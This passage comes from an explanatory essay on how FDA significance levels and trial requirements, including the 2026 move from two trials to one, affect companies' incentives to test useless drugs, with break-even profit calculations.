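No company that is certain its drug is useless would enter under any of these versions. Even in the accelerated one, a 5% chance of $800 million is worth only $40 million. The high numbers come from companies that are almost certain their drug is useless. With a single trial and a possible $25 billion, a risk-neutral company will pay $200 million even if it thinks its drug has only a 0.8% chance of working. Such a drug wins approval by luck 0.5% of the time and on merit at most 0.8% of the time, so about 39% of these approvals go to useless drugs.

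Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might consider a looser significance level for less lucrative drugs. That advice is sensitive to the cost of the trial. If the trial cost $50 million, as Bates and colleagues assume, the accelerated bound for a $1 billion drug would rise from 20% to 83% for risk-neutral companies. The bound for a single trial and a $25 billion drug would rise from 39% to 73%.

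### The proposal for levels up to 30%

Montazerhodjat and Lo's Bayesian analysis leaves out companies' incentives to enter. In the 2019 version, written with Isakov, they called for significance levels between 1% and 30%, depending on the disease.

By Tetenov's averages, a company with a useless drug would expect to earn $241 million from a $119 million trial under a 30% test. That test would deter such companies only in markets worth less than about $400 million. A 1% test, at the other end of the range, would deter them in markets worth up to $12 billion.

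A looser test may still be right for a deadly disease. Suppose an effective drug does ten times as much good as a useless one does harm, and its average trial result is two standard errors better than no effect. Moving from a 15% test to a 30% test raises the effective drug's chance of approval from 83% to 93%. At Tetenov's averages, the 30% test also attracts every useless drug and approves 30% of them. The looser test is then better only if there are fewer than about three useless drugs, including the shelved ones it would attract, for each effective one.

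### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials, with exceptions. Those exceptions have since become common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that novel drugs approved from 2017 to 2024 were most often supported by a single study.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, made this the general rule in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The default is now one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence, even for common diseases, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). In June the FDA issued revised draft guidance to the same effect, which will replace its 1998 guidance once final. The comment period ran until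 September 22, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a company relying on one trial must generally show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong". How well the new default deters companies from submitting useless drugs depends on how strictly the FDA interprets these terms. Dropping the second trial may also halve the cost of the trials.

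| Requirement | Chance that a placebo passes | Break-even profit, $50 million cost | Break-even profit, $25 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials at the usual level | 0.0625% | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| One trial at the usual level | 2.5% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| One trial with a p-value below 0.005 | 0.25% | $20 billion | $10 billion |

The last row is close to past practice for many drugs. Bates and colleagues cite a review of drugs approved on a single main trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases. Every one of those trials had a p-value below 0.005. If the FDA keeps to that standard, most companies would still lose money on average by testing a useless drug. If it accepts results significant at the usual 5% level, a company testing a useless drug with a $10 billion market would gain $200 million or more on average.

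Confirmatory evidence can make up the difference, but this depends on when companies learn whether they have it. Suppose one useless drug in ten has supportive evidence by chance. If companies must pay for the trial before they know whether they will have this evidence, a useless drug's chance of approval falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. If the evidence already exists, a company can look through its abandoned drugs and test only those that have it. Each useless drug it tests then has a 2.5% chance of approval, so the extra requirement reduces the number of useless drugs that enter trials but doesn't make those that enter less profitable.

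The theory does not require two trials. Two trials that each pass an effective drug 80% of the time will both pass it only 64% of the time. One trial with the same total number of patients and the same 0.0625% chance of passing a placebo would pass that drug 77% of the time. If it cost as much as the two trials, it would deter companies with useless drugs equally well and pass more of the effective drugs. However, a second trial also guards against a flaw in the first that makes its true error rate higher than planned.

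### What the calculations leave out

The FDA also reviews safety, laboratory results and earlier trials. A reviewer in The Cancer Letter objected on these grounds to an earlier estimate of when ineffective drugs would be profitable, and added that companies must first get them through Phase II. In the reviewer's example, a company starts with 400 ineffective drugs. It spends $1.8 billion on the 360 that fail in Phase II and $880 million on Phase III trials of the other 40, and gets one approved. That drug would have to earn about $2.7 billion for the company to break even. This is a good objection for new drugs. But if the drugs had passed Phase II before the company shelved them, the earlier money is already spent, and the approved drug has to earn only the $880 million that the Phase III trials cost.

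Bates and colleagues list other deterrents that their calculation omits: insurers may pay little for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and the company may lose the trust of regulators and customers. A $1 billion lawsuit over a useless drug reduces the expected gain from the accelerated version by only $49 million, because the company faces it only if the drug wins approval. Any damage the trial itself does to the company's reputation reduces the gain by its full amount, whether or not the drug is approved. To make a $10 billion market unattractive in the accelerated version, lawsuits and lost sales together would have to remove about 90% of the profit.

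The FDA can also use its discretion leniently, and occasional leniency can undo most of the deterrence. Bates and colleagues cite a study of borderline decisions from 2013 to 2018 that found no consistent standard for substantial evidence. If the FDA required two successes but approved one in ten of the drugs that succeeded in exactly one trial, a placebo's chance of approval would rise from 0.0625% to 0.55%, and the break-even profit would fall from $80 billion to about $9 billion.

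Deterrence is also harder when companies don't know whether their drugs work. If the trials cost $50 million and the market is worth $10 billion, the two-trial standard easily deters a company that knows its drug is useless. But if effective drugs pass both trials 64% of the time, the trials are worthwhile for a company whose drug has only a 0.7% chance of working. About 12% of the approvals given to companies with exactly that chance would be for useless drugs.

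Finally, because the FDA doesn't cap profits, it would have to forecast each drug's market. If it expected a drug to earn $1 billion and set a 5% test, a company that knew the market was worth $10 billion would gain $450 million on average from a useless drug.

A regulator that has to keep a conventional significance level can instead change companies' costs or profits. To deter useless drugs in a $10 billion market with one trial at the usual level, it would have to require a trial that costs $250 million. Tetenov interprets the US Orphan Drug Act as a change in the opposite direction, since it tried to lower costs and raise profits for drugs for rare conditions. This makes it worthwhile to test a larger number of effective drugs in small markets, but it also reduces the loss a company can expect from testing a useless one.
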